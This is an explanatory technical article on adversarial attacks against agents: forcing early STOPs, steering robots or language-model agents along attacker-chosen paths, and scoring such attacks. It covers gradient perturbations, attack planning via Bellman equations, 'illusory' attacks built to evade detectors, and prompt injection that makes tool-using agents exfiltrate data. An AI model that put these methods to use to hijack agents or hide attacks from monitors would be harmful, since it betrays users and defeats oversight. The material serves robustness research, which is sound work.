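# Attacks that make an agent stop early or follow a chosen path, compared with one-step misclassification

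## From a wrong label to a failed task: the basic ideas

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning model's input to make the model produce a wrong output. The best-known attacks target image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. An agent, such as a robot crossing a building or a language model that searches the web and edits files, acts, observes the result, and acts again, sometimes dozens of times before the task ends. An attacker can try to cause an error in a single step, or can target the whole task by making the agent stop too early or follow a path the attacker chose.

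Suppose a delivery robot in an office building is told to take a parcel to the kitchen, and an attack changes one output of its neural network. If the robot mistakes one door for another as a result, it may turn back two metres later and still deliver the parcel. But if the changed output makes it stop for good, the parcel stays in the corridor.

### One picture, one label

A classifier f gives a picture x the label f(x). An adversarial example is a picture x + d, where d is a small change to the pixels, such that f(x + d) ≠ f(x). In this untargeted form, any wrong label will do. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and worked with the targeted form. They picked a label l in advance and searched for the smallest d with f(x + d) = l, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. AlexNet, an image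 network of the time, labelled every altered photograph in one of their sets an ostrich.

Without a limit on d, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the whole picture with another. The usual limit is ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no colour value may change by more than ε. For small pictures, researchers commonly set ε to 8/255, which is eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

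Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap way to find d, the fast gradient sign method. Training a network relies on a loss J, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label y. The attacker computes the gradient of J with respect to the picture, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Then the attacker moves every value by exactly ε in the harmful direction:

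d = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the label they want. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces a widely copied illustration in which a network labels a panda a gibbon after a change to the image that no viewer would notice.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, to explain why such faint changes are so effective. With n inputs and weights of average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the size of the picture, even though the limit ε stays the same. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007, changing one value shifts the total by about 0.007m and changing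 all of them shifts it by about 1,054m. Random noise has no such effect because its changes mostly cancel out. When Szegedy and colleagues tested a classifier on handwritten digits, it still got 51% right under noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but it got none right under far smaller adversarial changes.

The weakness persists more than a decade later. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard network that labels 94.78% of clean pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes, and 0% under attack. Adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures with their correct labels to the training data, helps a good deal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 hardened models for the same benchmark, the best of which scores 75.28% under attack. That model labels 93.6% of clean pictures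 correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so the protection reduces accuracy on clean pictures. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 79.7% on clean pictures and 62.3% under attack for the best of four hardened models, with ε half as large as on CIFAR-10. These scores under attack are upper bounds, since a stronger, untried attack may exist. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes resisting such attacks without losing accuracy as an open problem.

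All these figures count single outputs. They measure one-step misclassification, in which an attack changes the output for one input and is judged by that output alone. The attack's per-decision success rate is the share of outputs it changes as intended.

### The agent's loop

The delivery robot's camera provides an observation, its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions) picks a movement, the robot moves, and then the cycle repeats. The robot operates in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes what it observes next. A classifier's test set is not a closed loop, because the label the network gives one picture doesn't affect the next picture. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start until the robot stops or time runs out, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that episode.

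Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, write this down for simulated houses. They represent a house as a map of places with links between neighbours. At place v at time t the agent can choose from

A(vₜ) = N(vₜ) ∪ {STOP}

where N(vₜ) is the set of neighbouring places. The policy takes the instruction, the places so far and the views from them, and gives each action a probability. The agent carries out the likeliest. At a junction that leads to an office, a stairwell and the kitchen, the robot therefore has four options, and one of them ends the episode. *NavJev* (2026) uses much the same scheme for continuous space. The agent receives twelve views that cover the full circle around it, works out a set of reachable points, and picks one of them or STOP, until it stops or hits a step limit.

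STOP is on the list of actions because a robot can pass through its goal by luck. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends that every navigation agent have a special action to declare the episode over, and that evaluators judge the agent by where it takes this action, not by any better position it reached earlier. *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) still counts an episode as complete only after an explicit STOP. Under this rule, a robot sent to the kitchen fails if it passes through without stopping there, just as it fails if it stops in the corridor.

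Choosing when to STOP is hard even without an attacker. *Learning to Stop* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2020) reports that earlier agents treated STOP like any other action and often failed to stop at the destination, even when they were on the right path. An attacker can aim for the opposite error and make the robot stop before it arrives, which leaves it no later steps in which to recover, as it would have after a wrong turn.

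Language-model agents run a similar loop in text. Vassilev and colleagues describe software that prompts the model, processes the output (by calling a search tool, for instance), puts the result into the next prompt, and repeats. The final answer corresponds to STOP.

### What the attacker wants

The attacker's least demanding aim is to make the task fail in any way, so that the parcel does not reach the kitchen, wherever else it ends up. A forced early stop is more specific, since the agent has to end or abandon the task before it is complete. Trajectory steering is more demanding still, because the robot must follow a path or reach an end state that the attacker chose, such as a loading bay where an accomplice waits. Yang and colleagues mention harms like these, including a diverted delivery robot and a surveillance drone that ends its rounds early.

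They write the attacker's path as a list of places with STOP at the end. A forced stop is then the shortest possible path, and only one decision has to go the attacker's way. Steering requires several such decisions in a row, including some that the robot makes after the thing that misled it is out of view.

Making an agent fail and steering it to a chosen outcome need separate scores. If an attacker wants a robot to go to the loading bay, a robot that goes there fails its user's task, but it could also fail by ending up somewhere else. The task success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the user's task, and the attacker-goal success rate is the share that end in the state or path the attacker wanted. A fall in the task success rate is therefore only weak evidence about the attacker-goal success rate.

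*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) defines forced early termination for language-model agents as carrying out only the first j of k declared steps, with j < k, and then giving a final answer as though the rest had been completed. An agent can also wrongly judge that a task is incomplete. *LoopTrap* (2026) studies planted text that keeps an agent working in a loop when it should finish.

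### What the attacker controls and knows

Attackers differ in what they can touch.

- They may control every observation and alter each camera image before the policy receives it. This takes a way into the robot's software or, as Yang and colleagues note, enough physical access to put a transparent film over the lens.
- They may control one object in the surroundings, such as a chair beside the corridor. Nobody has to touch the robot, but the same chair must then work from several viewpoints.
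- They may control the written instruction, and change a word or add a phrase to the request about the kitchen.
- They may control text that the agent reads along the way, such as a web page or an email. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. It works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.
- In a game, they may control nothing except an opponent's moves.

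The 2025 survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* covers attacks that alter each frame and attacks that use 3D objects, and describes research on navigation agents as still relatively limited.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its full structure and weights, which the gradient formula above requires. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker can only query the model, but recent methods for attacking image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also train a substitute model, build the attack against that model, and then try the attack on the real one. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples carry over between networks, though very unevenly. In their tests on handwritten digits,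 models' error rates on examples built for other models ranged from 2% to 87%.

An attacker with full knowledge of the model may not know the situation the agent will face. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the agent's weights and a model of the building, but doesn't know which instruction the robot will be following or which route it will arrive by.

### The attack on every frame

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the classifier method to agents almost unchanged. They attacked policies that play Atari video games from the screen, trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Unlike a labeled picture, a game screen does not come with a correct answer, so they treated the action the policy ranked highest as the correct one. They computed the fast gradient sign change against that action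 and repeated the process for each new frame.

Across four games and three training methods, changing each pixel value by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. This change is too small to survive conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image, so an attacker would have to alter the input between the screen and the policy. The attack also worked, though less strongly, when the attacker computed the changes on a separately trained policy for the same game.

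Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, called this the uniform attack and described it as a direct extension of attacks on classifiers, because it computes the change to each frame independently. They thought it missed what distinguishes agents from classifiers. An attack on an agent is measured by how much reward it takes away, and a wrong action may not reduce the reward at all. Because each action also influences what the agent observes next, an attacker can plan a sequence of changes that lures the agent to a chosen state.

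### When one changed decision changes the outcome

Lin and colleagues use Pong, the video game of table tennis, to show that changing an agent's decision matters only at some moments. When the ball is close to the paddle, a slight change to the screen makes the agent move down instead of up, and it misses the ball. The change has no effect on the score when the ball is far away, because no particular move matters yet. This is why later work took an interest in choosing which frames to attack. For any attack on an agent, the general question is when changing one decision changes the outcome of the task.

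Sometimes other parts of the system keep a model's error from changing what the agent does. In tests in the driving simulator CARLA, *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found places where a printed pattern changed the direction the network predicted but not the steering command. Hand-written rules and a conventional controller came between the two, so the attack succeeded against the network without changing how the car drove. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026), which studies false text fed to robots that plan with a language model, makes a similar distinction in its scoring. One test checks whether the plan adopts the attacker's goal, and another checks whether that goal has been met in the robot's surroundings at the end, so an attack can pass the first and fail the second.

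The delivery robot may correct a wrong turn at the next junction, but an agent with a memory may also carry false information into later steps. *ARB4WM* (2026) proposes to tell these cases apart by attacking only the first half of an episode and then checking whether the agent recovers.

Changing more decisions does not always do more harm, either. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid in which the routes to the best and worst outcomes share a square, and both require a move to the right from there. An attack that stops the agent from taking its preferred action at every step also prevents that move, and so keeps the agent from the worst outcome. In the office building, the kitchen and the loading bay might be behind the same door, and an attacker who wants the parcel taken to the loading bay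 would have to let the robot through that door.

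## Mathematical results on attacks that span many steps

An attacker who wants the parcel at the loading bay has to decide which camera images to alter. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a mathematical form that many later papers use.

### A model of altered observations

These results start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards, in which a reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. If no reward exceeds 1, the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

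Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds an attacker ν and, for each state s, a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show in its place. In state s the attacker shows the agent ν(s), the agent picks an action with probabilities π(a | ν(s)), and the environment moves on from the true state s. For example, a false GPS reading does not move a car, but the car may hit a wall because it plans its route from the wrong place. The set B(s) limits what the attacker can show the agent, just as ε limits how much an attacker can change a picture.

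In this model the attacker chooses how to alter the agent's observation in each state separately. The model is therefore a better description of an attacker who controls the camera feed than of one who can only alter a chair beside the corridor.

### Planning the attack

Suppose the agent's policy π does not change. Let V(s) be the return that the agent can expect from state s under the most harmful attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that V satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

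V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each permitted false observation ŝ, the attacker works out which actions the agent would take, where those actions would lead from the true state, and what reward the agent would receive now and later. The attacker then picks the observation that gives the agent the lowest total reward. If γ were 0, the term γV(s′) would vanish and only the next reward would matter, much as in one-step misclassification. With γ above 0, the attacker may accept a harmless action now because it leads the agent to a worse state later.

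One can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge.

Planning the attack is therefore a Markov decision process. The attacker's actions are the states they can show the agent, the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's reward, and the agent is part of the attacker's environment. By the standard theory, a best attack always exists, and the attacker gains nothing from acting at random. The construction also works with other rewards. An attacker who gets a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the loading bay is planning trajectory steering, and one who gets a reward of 1 when the robot takes STOP outside the kitchen is planning a forced early stop.

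Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used this construction to show that fragile neural networks are not the only source of vulnerability. Their agent crosses a small grid with one goal and several traps. It uses an exact table of the best action for every square, so it has no network and no approximation error. By shifting the agent's reading of its position by one square, an attacker can make it walk into a trap again and again and never reach the goal. They also point out that a black-box attacker can learn such an attack by trial and error.

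### No policy is best everywhere

The defender's problem is harder than the attacker's. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best in every state, and that policy can be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Zhang and colleagues prove that under attack, a random policy may beat every deterministic one, and there may be no policy that is best in every state.

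The proof is an example with three states and two actions, stay and move on. Moving on leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. In state 1, moving on earns 1 and staying earns nothing. In states 2 and 3, these rewards are swapped. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

Without an attack, the best policy is to move on from state 1 and then stay, which earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100. The attacker can reduce this to zero by showing the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, so that it stays, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3, so that it moves on. Neither action earns anything. The same attack works on every deterministic policy that stays in one state and moves on in another, because the attacker can trigger whichever action is wrong. Of the eight deterministic policies, it fails only against "always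 stay" and "always move on".

| Policy | Return from states 1, 2, 3 without attack | Return from states 1, 2, 3 under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move on in 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The coin-tossing policy ignores its observations, so the attacker cannot influence its actions. No deterministic policy does at least as well in all three states, since "always stay" earns no reward when it starts in state 1 and "always move on" earns about 33 from any starting state.

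No policy is best from every state. Tossing a coin earns less than "always stay" from states 2 and 3, where "always stay" earns 100. A policy that was best everywhere would have to match that 100 and also earn at least 50 from state 1. To earn anything from state 1, it must sometimes move on at the sight of at least one state. The attacker can then show that state when the agent is really in state 2 or 3, which makes the agent sometimes leave and pushes its return below 100.

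A designer who knows how likely each starting state is can still choose between these policies. If all three states are equally likely, "always stay" averages 67 and the coin 50. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves the same non-existence result for groups of agents. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when the attacker can alter observations, finding even an approximately best defence is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Finding the best attack is not hard in this sense.

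Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, think the three-state example is atypical. They consider attacks in which the true state and the state shown to the agent always have the same best action. They prove that under this condition the best policy without an attack is also the best policy under attack, and that it is deterministic. They argue that in complex tasks the condition fails for very few states. That is plausible for faint pixel changes, which do not move the ball in Pong. They attribute agents' failures under such changes to ordinary training, which keeps a network's errors small on average but not in the worst case. The condition is much less plausible when an attacker can make the stairwell door look like the kitchen door, because the two doors require different actions.

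### How much return an attack can take away

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let q be the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state. They measure the change by total variation distance, the most by which two sets of probabilities can differ on any group of actions. The loss of return, from any starting state, is then at most

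2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · Rmax · q

where Rmax is the largest reward in absolute size. For γ = 0.99 the bracket is 1 + 0.99/0.0001 = 9,901. With rewards between 0 and 1 and q = 0.01, the permitted loss is about 198. But the return never exceeds 100 in that case, so the bound rules out nothing. (The printed proof also seems to drop a factor 1/(1 − γ) from its first term. Restoring it gives 200 and changes nothing here.) To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, q would have to be about 0.00005.

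The formula is still useful because it shows what the permitted loss depends on. The loss is zero for an agent whose action probabilities never change, such as the coin-tosser, and it falls in proportion to q. Designers can therefore try to reduce q in training, as Zhang and colleagues later did in games and simulated control. The permitted loss also grows roughly with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is about the number of steps that matter.

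For this case a direct calculation gives a tighter figure. If q is 0.01, we can pair an attacked episode with an unattacked one so that the two agents choose the same action with a probability of at least 0.99 at each step. The two episodes are identical until the first step where the actions differ. In the worst case, the agent earns 1 at every step before that and nothing from then on, so its return is 0.99/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, instead of 100. A premature STOP has exactly this effect. If each wrong action loses only the reward for its own step, the return falls by 1. The same small change at each step can therefore reduce the return by 1% or by about half, depending on whether the agent can recover.

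*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves separate bounds for one altered observation and for a whole altered episode. It studies agents that must keep a cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit while they earn reward. With q = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 again, a cost of at most 1 per step, and an agent that is always one step from danger, altering one observation can add at most 2 to the expected cost. The bound for altering all of them is 992. Since the total cost can't exceed 100, only the one-step bound is informative.

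### Errors that grow and errors that fade

Lost reward measures how badly the user's task goes. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove a bound for steering. Their attacker changes a few letters in a robot's written instructions, but the argument holds for any attack that changes what the robot does.

Take a reference controller that would bring the robot to the attacker's target. Let dₖ be the distance, at the k-th decision, between the state of the attacked robot and the state on the reference path. Let eₖ be the mismatch, that is, the difference between the action the attacked robot takes and the action the reference controller would take in that same state. The proof needs three constants:

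- Lₛ limits how far apart two states can end up after the same action, as a multiple of their distance before it.
- Lᵤ limits how much a difference in the action changes the next state.
- L* limits how much the reference controller's action changes from one state to a nearby one.

At each decision the existing gap dₖ contributes at most Lₛdₖ to the next gap. The difference between the two robots' actions contributes the rest. That difference is at most eₖ, the mismatch, plus L*dₖ, because the reference controller itself acts differently in the two states. Together this gives

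dₖ₊₁ ≤ Lₛdₖ + Lᵤ(eₖ + L*dₖ) = αdₖ + Lᵤeₖ, with α = Lₛ + LᵤL*

Both robots start in the same place, so d₀ = 0. Applying the inequality K times gives the tracking bound:

d_K ≤ Lᵤ · (α^(K−1) · e₀ + α^(K−2) · e₁ + … + e_(K−1))

Suppose there are 20 decisions, every mismatch is 0.01 and Lᵤ is 1. The final gap is then at most 0.57 for α = 1.1, 0.20 for α = 1 and 0.09 for α = 0.9. The first mismatch counts about six times as much as the last in this bound when α = 1.1, and about a seventh as much when α = 0.9. Over 100 decisions, the bound would be about 1,400 for α = 1.1 and 0.1 for α = 0.9.

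A system with α above 1 can amplify errors. For example, a robot that drifts slightly to one side of a junction may see a different door, turn towards it, and end up in another wing of the building. When α is below 1, the system corrects errors, as a robot does when it keeps returning to the middle of the corridor.

Error correction limits how far an attack can push a robot off the user's intended path if that path is the reference, but it helps the attacker when the reference is the attacker's path, as in the proof by Puthumanaillam and colleagues. A robot that has accepted a false destination will correct its small errors on the way there. Its arrival is guaranteed only if the final gap is smaller than the margin by which the reference path ends inside the target area. With a margin of 0.1 in the same units, the 20-step robot with α = 0.9 is certain to arrive, but the bound does not guarantee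 arrival for the other two. The proof needs a separate margin to guarantee that the user's task fails, so the two outcomes are distinct in the proof as well as in the scoring.

The factor α is pessimistic because it adds the size of the controller's correction even when the correction reduces the gap. If a point on a line moves by adding its action to its present position, and a controller always moves it halfway to a target, any gap halves at every step, but the formula gives α = 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Replacing α with the factor by which the gap changes once the controller reacts, here 0.5, fixes this and leaves the rest of the derivation the same. Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe their conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and they note that smoothness can fail where a gripper makes or loses contact. It also fails at a choice between STOP and going on, where a slight difference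 in what the robot sees can produce a completely different action.

The mismatch eₖ refers to states that the attacked robot reaches. Testing an altered instruction only on images recorded during normal operation measures its effect in states the attacked robot may never visit. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore ran candidate instructions through whole tasks when searching for attacks on simulated and physical robots.

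### One forced action and a chosen path

For choices between separate options, such as doors, probabilities are more useful than distances. Suppose an attack forces the action the attacker wants in 76% of decisions. If a path needs five forced decisions, and each succeeds independently, the chance of forcing the whole path is 0.76⁵, or about 25%. For the whole path to succeed 76% of the time, the attacker would need a per-decision success rate of about 95%.

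A forced stop needs only one success. If the attacker can try at each of five steps, again independently, the chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.24⁵, or more than 99.9%. At the same success rate per decision, an attempt to force a chosen path usually fails.

The five decisions are probably not independent, though. The same altered instruction or object usually acts on all of them, so a robot that it fools once is probably easier to fool again. If the five decisions always succeeded or failed together, the path would succeed 76% of the time. Dependence can also work against the attacker, because after two forced turns the altered object may be out of view, or the robot may be somewhere the attack was not tuned for. With a 76% rate at each decision, the chance of completing the path could in principle be anything from 0% to 76%. The robot might also have taken some of the five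 turns without the attack, and if the attacker cares only about the end state, several paths may lead to it. The attacker-goal success rate therefore has to be measured over full episodes.

### Staying plausible over time

To stay hidden from an agent, an attacker has to make a whole sequence of images look normal. Each altered image may show a believable corridor, but a door that is on the left in one image and on the right in the next can reveal the attack. The attacker in the state-adversarial model chooses each altered observation from the current state alone, which tends to produce such contradictions. In the grid with traps, Zhang and colleagues computed a policy that uses past observations and remains effective against the same attacker.

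Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define detectability over the whole sequence. Let ρ be the probability distribution of the agent's observations and actions over an episode without an attack, and ρ_ν the same distribution under attack ν. They require

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ a chosen threshold

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. At a threshold of zero the attack is a perfect illusory attack. No test on the agent's observations and actions can then reveal it, however many episodes the agent collects.

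They give an example with a single decision. An episode starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. An attacker who always shows the wrong state cuts the agent's expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees A in two thirds of episodes, which makes the attack detectable over many episodes. A perfect illusory attacker always lies in state A and lies half the time in state B, so the agent sees A in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of episodes, the same as without an attack. To stay hidden in this way, the attacker has to leave the agent an expected return of 1/6.

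For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect attacks in simulators whose starting positions are symmetric. The attacker first shows the agent the mirror image of the true starting position. After that, the attacker ignores the real system and shows what the laws of motion would produce from the false start, given the agent's actions, so the agent sees a consistent but false episode.

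They also trained attacks with a small threshold above zero and tested them on four simulated control tasks, against a detector that raises a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes. At the larger of two limits on the size of the changes, the detector caught conventional attacks in 96% to 100% of episodes and illusory ones in at most 4%. Avoiding detection weakened the attacks more in some tasks than in others. In a pole-balancing task, the score fell from 500 to 9 under a conventional attack and to 11 under an illusory one. In a running task, it fell from 2,595 to −1,644 under a conventional attack and to −241 under an illusory one. The perfect attack on a hopping robot was much weaker and reduced the score from 958 to 679.

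Ten people also watched short clips from two of the tasks. They called 81% of clips under one conventional attack suspicious, compared with 32% of clips under illusory attacks and 34% of clips with no attack. With so few viewers and such a high rate of false alarms, this is weak evidence about what a trained operator would notice.

Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent gets no trustworthy report of its reward while it works. Such a report, like a call from the kitchen to say that the parcel never came, would expose even a perfect illusory attack. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that could pass this check because it raises the agent's reward. If a policy already earns the highest reward possible within a safety limit, any behaviour that earns more must break the limit. A delivery robot under this attack would deliver its parcels faster but collide with more people.

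## How the loss of task success is measured

An attack that raises an agent's reward looks harmless to anyone who checks only the reward. Researchers score attacks on agents in at least seven ways and call several of them "attack success rate".

### Counting decisions and episodes

For an attack on n single inputs, the per-decision success rate is

(1/n) · Σ 1[output i changes as the attacker intended]

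where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The rate gives a harmless turn in an open hall the same weight as a STOP in the corridor.

Over N whole episodes,

task success rate = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ

attacker-goal success rate = (1/N) · Σ Gᵢ

Sᵢ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task in episode i, and Gᵢ is 1 if the agent ends in the state or follows the path the attacker wanted. Both can be 1 in the same episode, so the attacker-goal success rate does not measure whether the user's task failed. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) studies planted text that makes a language-model agent carry out the attacker's instruction and then return to the user's task, so that the user notices nothing. Puthumanaillam and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the robot reaches the attacker's target and fails the user's task.

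The measured success rate also depends on what counts as meeting the attacker's goal. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for tool-using agents, includes an attacker who wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. The agent often did one of the two but never both, so the attack's success rate was 0%. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a strict rate, which requires the complete action with the right details, and a relaxed rate that includes attempts. Under the default instructions, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a success rate of zero, often because the model put off payments that lacked details. A rate of zero may therefore reflect caution about vague orders rather than resistance to attack. The researchers then told the model to act without asking for clarification.

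With language models, another model often judges success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how a judge's mistakes change the measured success rate. If the true rate is α, and the judge counts a share t of real successes and a share u of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is tα + u(1 − α). When α = 50%, a judge with t = 90% and u = 30% gives 60%, while one with t = 76% and u = 16% gives 46%, although both are right 80% of the time.

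### Reward, distance and path

Lost reward is the average return without the attack minus the average return with it. It suits video games, which already keep a score, but the size of the loss depends on how the designer set the rewards. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, trained one navigation agent with a reward equal to the distance by which each step brought it closer to the goal, plus 1 at the end for success or minus 1 for failure. Under this reward, a robot that starts 9 m from the kitchen earns 10 if it arrives. It earns −1 if an attack stops it before it moves, and also −1 if an attack steers it to a loading bay 9 m from the kitchen. The lost reward is 11 in both cases, so it does not distinguish the forced stop from the steering.

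Navigation researchers usually start from the distance to the goal. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, introduced Room-to-Room, a benchmark of 21,567 written instructions for routes through photographed buildings. They define the navigation error as the shortest walking distance between the place where the agent stops and the goal, and they count the episode as a success if the error is below 3 m. They also report oracle success:

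oracle success = 1 if the agent is within 3 m of the goal at any time, otherwise 0

This score ignores where the agent stops. If it is far above the task success rate, the agent has trouble knowing when to stop, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). A forced early stop usually lowers both scores, because the agent never gets near the goal.

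*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* introduced success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here lᵢ is the length of the shortest route to the goal and pᵢ the length of the route the agent took. A fall in SPL alone does not show whether an attack stopped robots or lengthened their routes. An SPL of 0.5 can mean that half the robots arrive by the shortest route and the rest fail, or that all of them arrive by routes twice as long as the shortest. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that pausing and turning on the spot do not lengthen a path, so an attack that made a robot spin for ten minutes before it went on would leave SPL unchanged. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing SPL between a set of long routes and a set of short ones. A 2 m detour lowers SPL to 0.71 on a 5 m route but only to 0.91 on a 20 m route.

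To score the whole path, Ilharco and colleagues adapted dynamic time warping, a method long used in speech processing. It pairs the points of a reference path R with those of the agent's path Q, in order, start with start and end with end. A point may have several partners. DTW(R, Q) is the smallest total distance between partners that any such pairing achieves. The normalized score is

nDTW = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d))

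where |R| is the number of points on the reference path and d is the success threshold, here 3 m. Identical paths score 1. Nine people ranked simulated paths by how well a robot had followed a given route, and their rankings agreed better with nDTW than with the older measures that Ilharco and colleagues tried.

However, even a poor match scores above zero on nDTW. An agent that wandered at random scored 0.28 on Room-to-Room. Yang and colleagues, who compare each robot's path with the attacker's, found a score of about 0.3 even without an attack, presumably in part because both paths begin at the same place. nDTW is also a weak measure of whether the agent ends in the right place, so Ilharco and colleagues offer SDTW, which multiplies nDTW by Sᵢ.

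### A forced stop close to the goal

In this example, the robot starts at one end of a straight corridor with five viewpoints 2.25 m apart, the average spacing in the Room-to-Room buildings. The kitchen is at the fifth viewpoint, 9 m away. With the reward described above, the measures have the following values.

| Where the robot stops | Success | Oracle success | SPL | nDTW | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
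| At the kitchen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.25 m short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 2.25 |
| 4.5 m short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 6.5 |
| 4.5 m past the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 6.5 |
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 11 |

If an attacker stops the robot one viewpoint early, the run still counts as a success, although the parcel remains in the corridor. Success weighted by path length (SPL) stays at 1 because its formula gives a path that is too short the same score as a perfect one. Only normalized dynamic time warping (nDTW) and the lost reward change.

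A tighter threshold would turn this stop into a failure. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* recommends a threshold of twice the robot's body width, or 0.4 m in its standard scenarios. It also recommends measuring the distance the robot would have to travel instead of the straight-line distance, since a robot that stops on the wrong side of a wall may be 1 m from the goal in a straight line but 15 m away by the shortest route. For their own stop attack, Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by counting how often the agent stops at the altered object, wherever the goal is.

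### One hundred deliveries

Suppose a robot attempts 100 deliveries. Without an attack, it completes 80 and happens to end up at the loading bay in 4 of the others. Under attack, it completes 50 and ends up at the loading bay, where the attacker wants it, in 20.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss of task success | 80 − 50 | 30 points |
| Relative loss of task success | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
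| Failures under attack | 100 − 50 | 50% |
| Attacker-goal success rate | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Attacker's gain | 20 − 4 | 16 points |

A paper could call any of these "attack success". *AgentDojo* uses "untargeted attack success rate" for the share of tasks that fail under attack. That rate is 50% here, although the robot fails 20 deliveries without an attacker. *AgentDojo*'s "targeted" rate would be 20%.

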